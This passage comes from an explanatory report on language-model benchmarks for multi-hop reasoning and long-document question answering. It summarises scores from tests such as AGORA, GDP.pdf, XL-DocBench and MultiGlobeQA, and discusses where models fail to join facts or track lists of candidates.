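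This suggests that most of the benefit came from finding the right documents in a long list. However, the model was still distracted enough to overlook some gold documents, since naming them raised its MuSiQue accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points when both were in the same part of the list. Extended reasoning also used about six times as many tokens on NeoQA.

Writing out steps can lower a model's score when the final answer is in the wrong form. *Omanic* (2026) tests models on multi-hop questions in multiple-choice and free-answer formats. Brief step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's exact-match score from 21.3% to 40.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose the right option more often with written steps, but its free-answer score fell because the scoring program could not extract the answer properly.

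### Leading models with the documents supplied

The position tests used small models, and the strongest current models probably overlook less. Leading models still make many errors in 2026 tests that supply them with documents, but these tests use long professional documents and harder questions than MuSiQue does, so their scores are not comparable with MuSiQue scores.

*AGORA* (June 2026) gives a model an archive of workplace documents and asks questions that each have a single numerical answer contained in the archive. When GPT-5.5 had to search the whole archive at once, its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%. Changing the software models use to search and read the files raised the benchmark's best result to 68.3%. Part of the difficulty is search, since the model has to decide which files to open.

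*GDP.pdf* (2026) tests models on professional documents such as construction drawings and insurance papers, giving them the one PDF they need and no tools. In the July results, the best model passed fewer than a third of the 100 questions. In some subjects, models did better when the answer was in a single table or figure, but they usually failed when it also depended on a footnote or a link to another page. These facts were in the same document, so a system can fail to join facts even when it has retrieved the right file. However, many of the questions also require reading drawings and plots, which is a separate skill from joining facts.

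*XL-DocBench* (August 2026) uses documents too long for some models to read in full. Claude Opus 4.6, which could read about 800,000 tokens, answered 39.8% of the questions correctly. Scores varied widely by question type. A system that used GPT-5.4 and retrieved pages from the document scored 55.2% on questions about what would follow if something in the document were different. No system scored above 35.8% on ranking items, 36.4% on finding what one set contains and another lacks, or 30.8% on checking that nothing is missing.

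The researchers conclude that models handle comparisons reasonably well once the right evidence is in the prompt, but struggle to keep track of a list of candidates. Counting across the Larne Street Library's annual reports requires keeping track of such a list.

*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), also from August, comes closest to testing only whether a model can join facts. Its questions are about places and how they relate to one another. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than those in the other three tests, received the needed facts as short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It had no web access, no passages to find and no irrelevant documents to sort through. It answered 89.9% of the questions and was right on 81.6% of those, or about 73% of all the questions. The sample was harder than the full benchmark, but the model could use its own tools and had no limit on how long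 it could reason.
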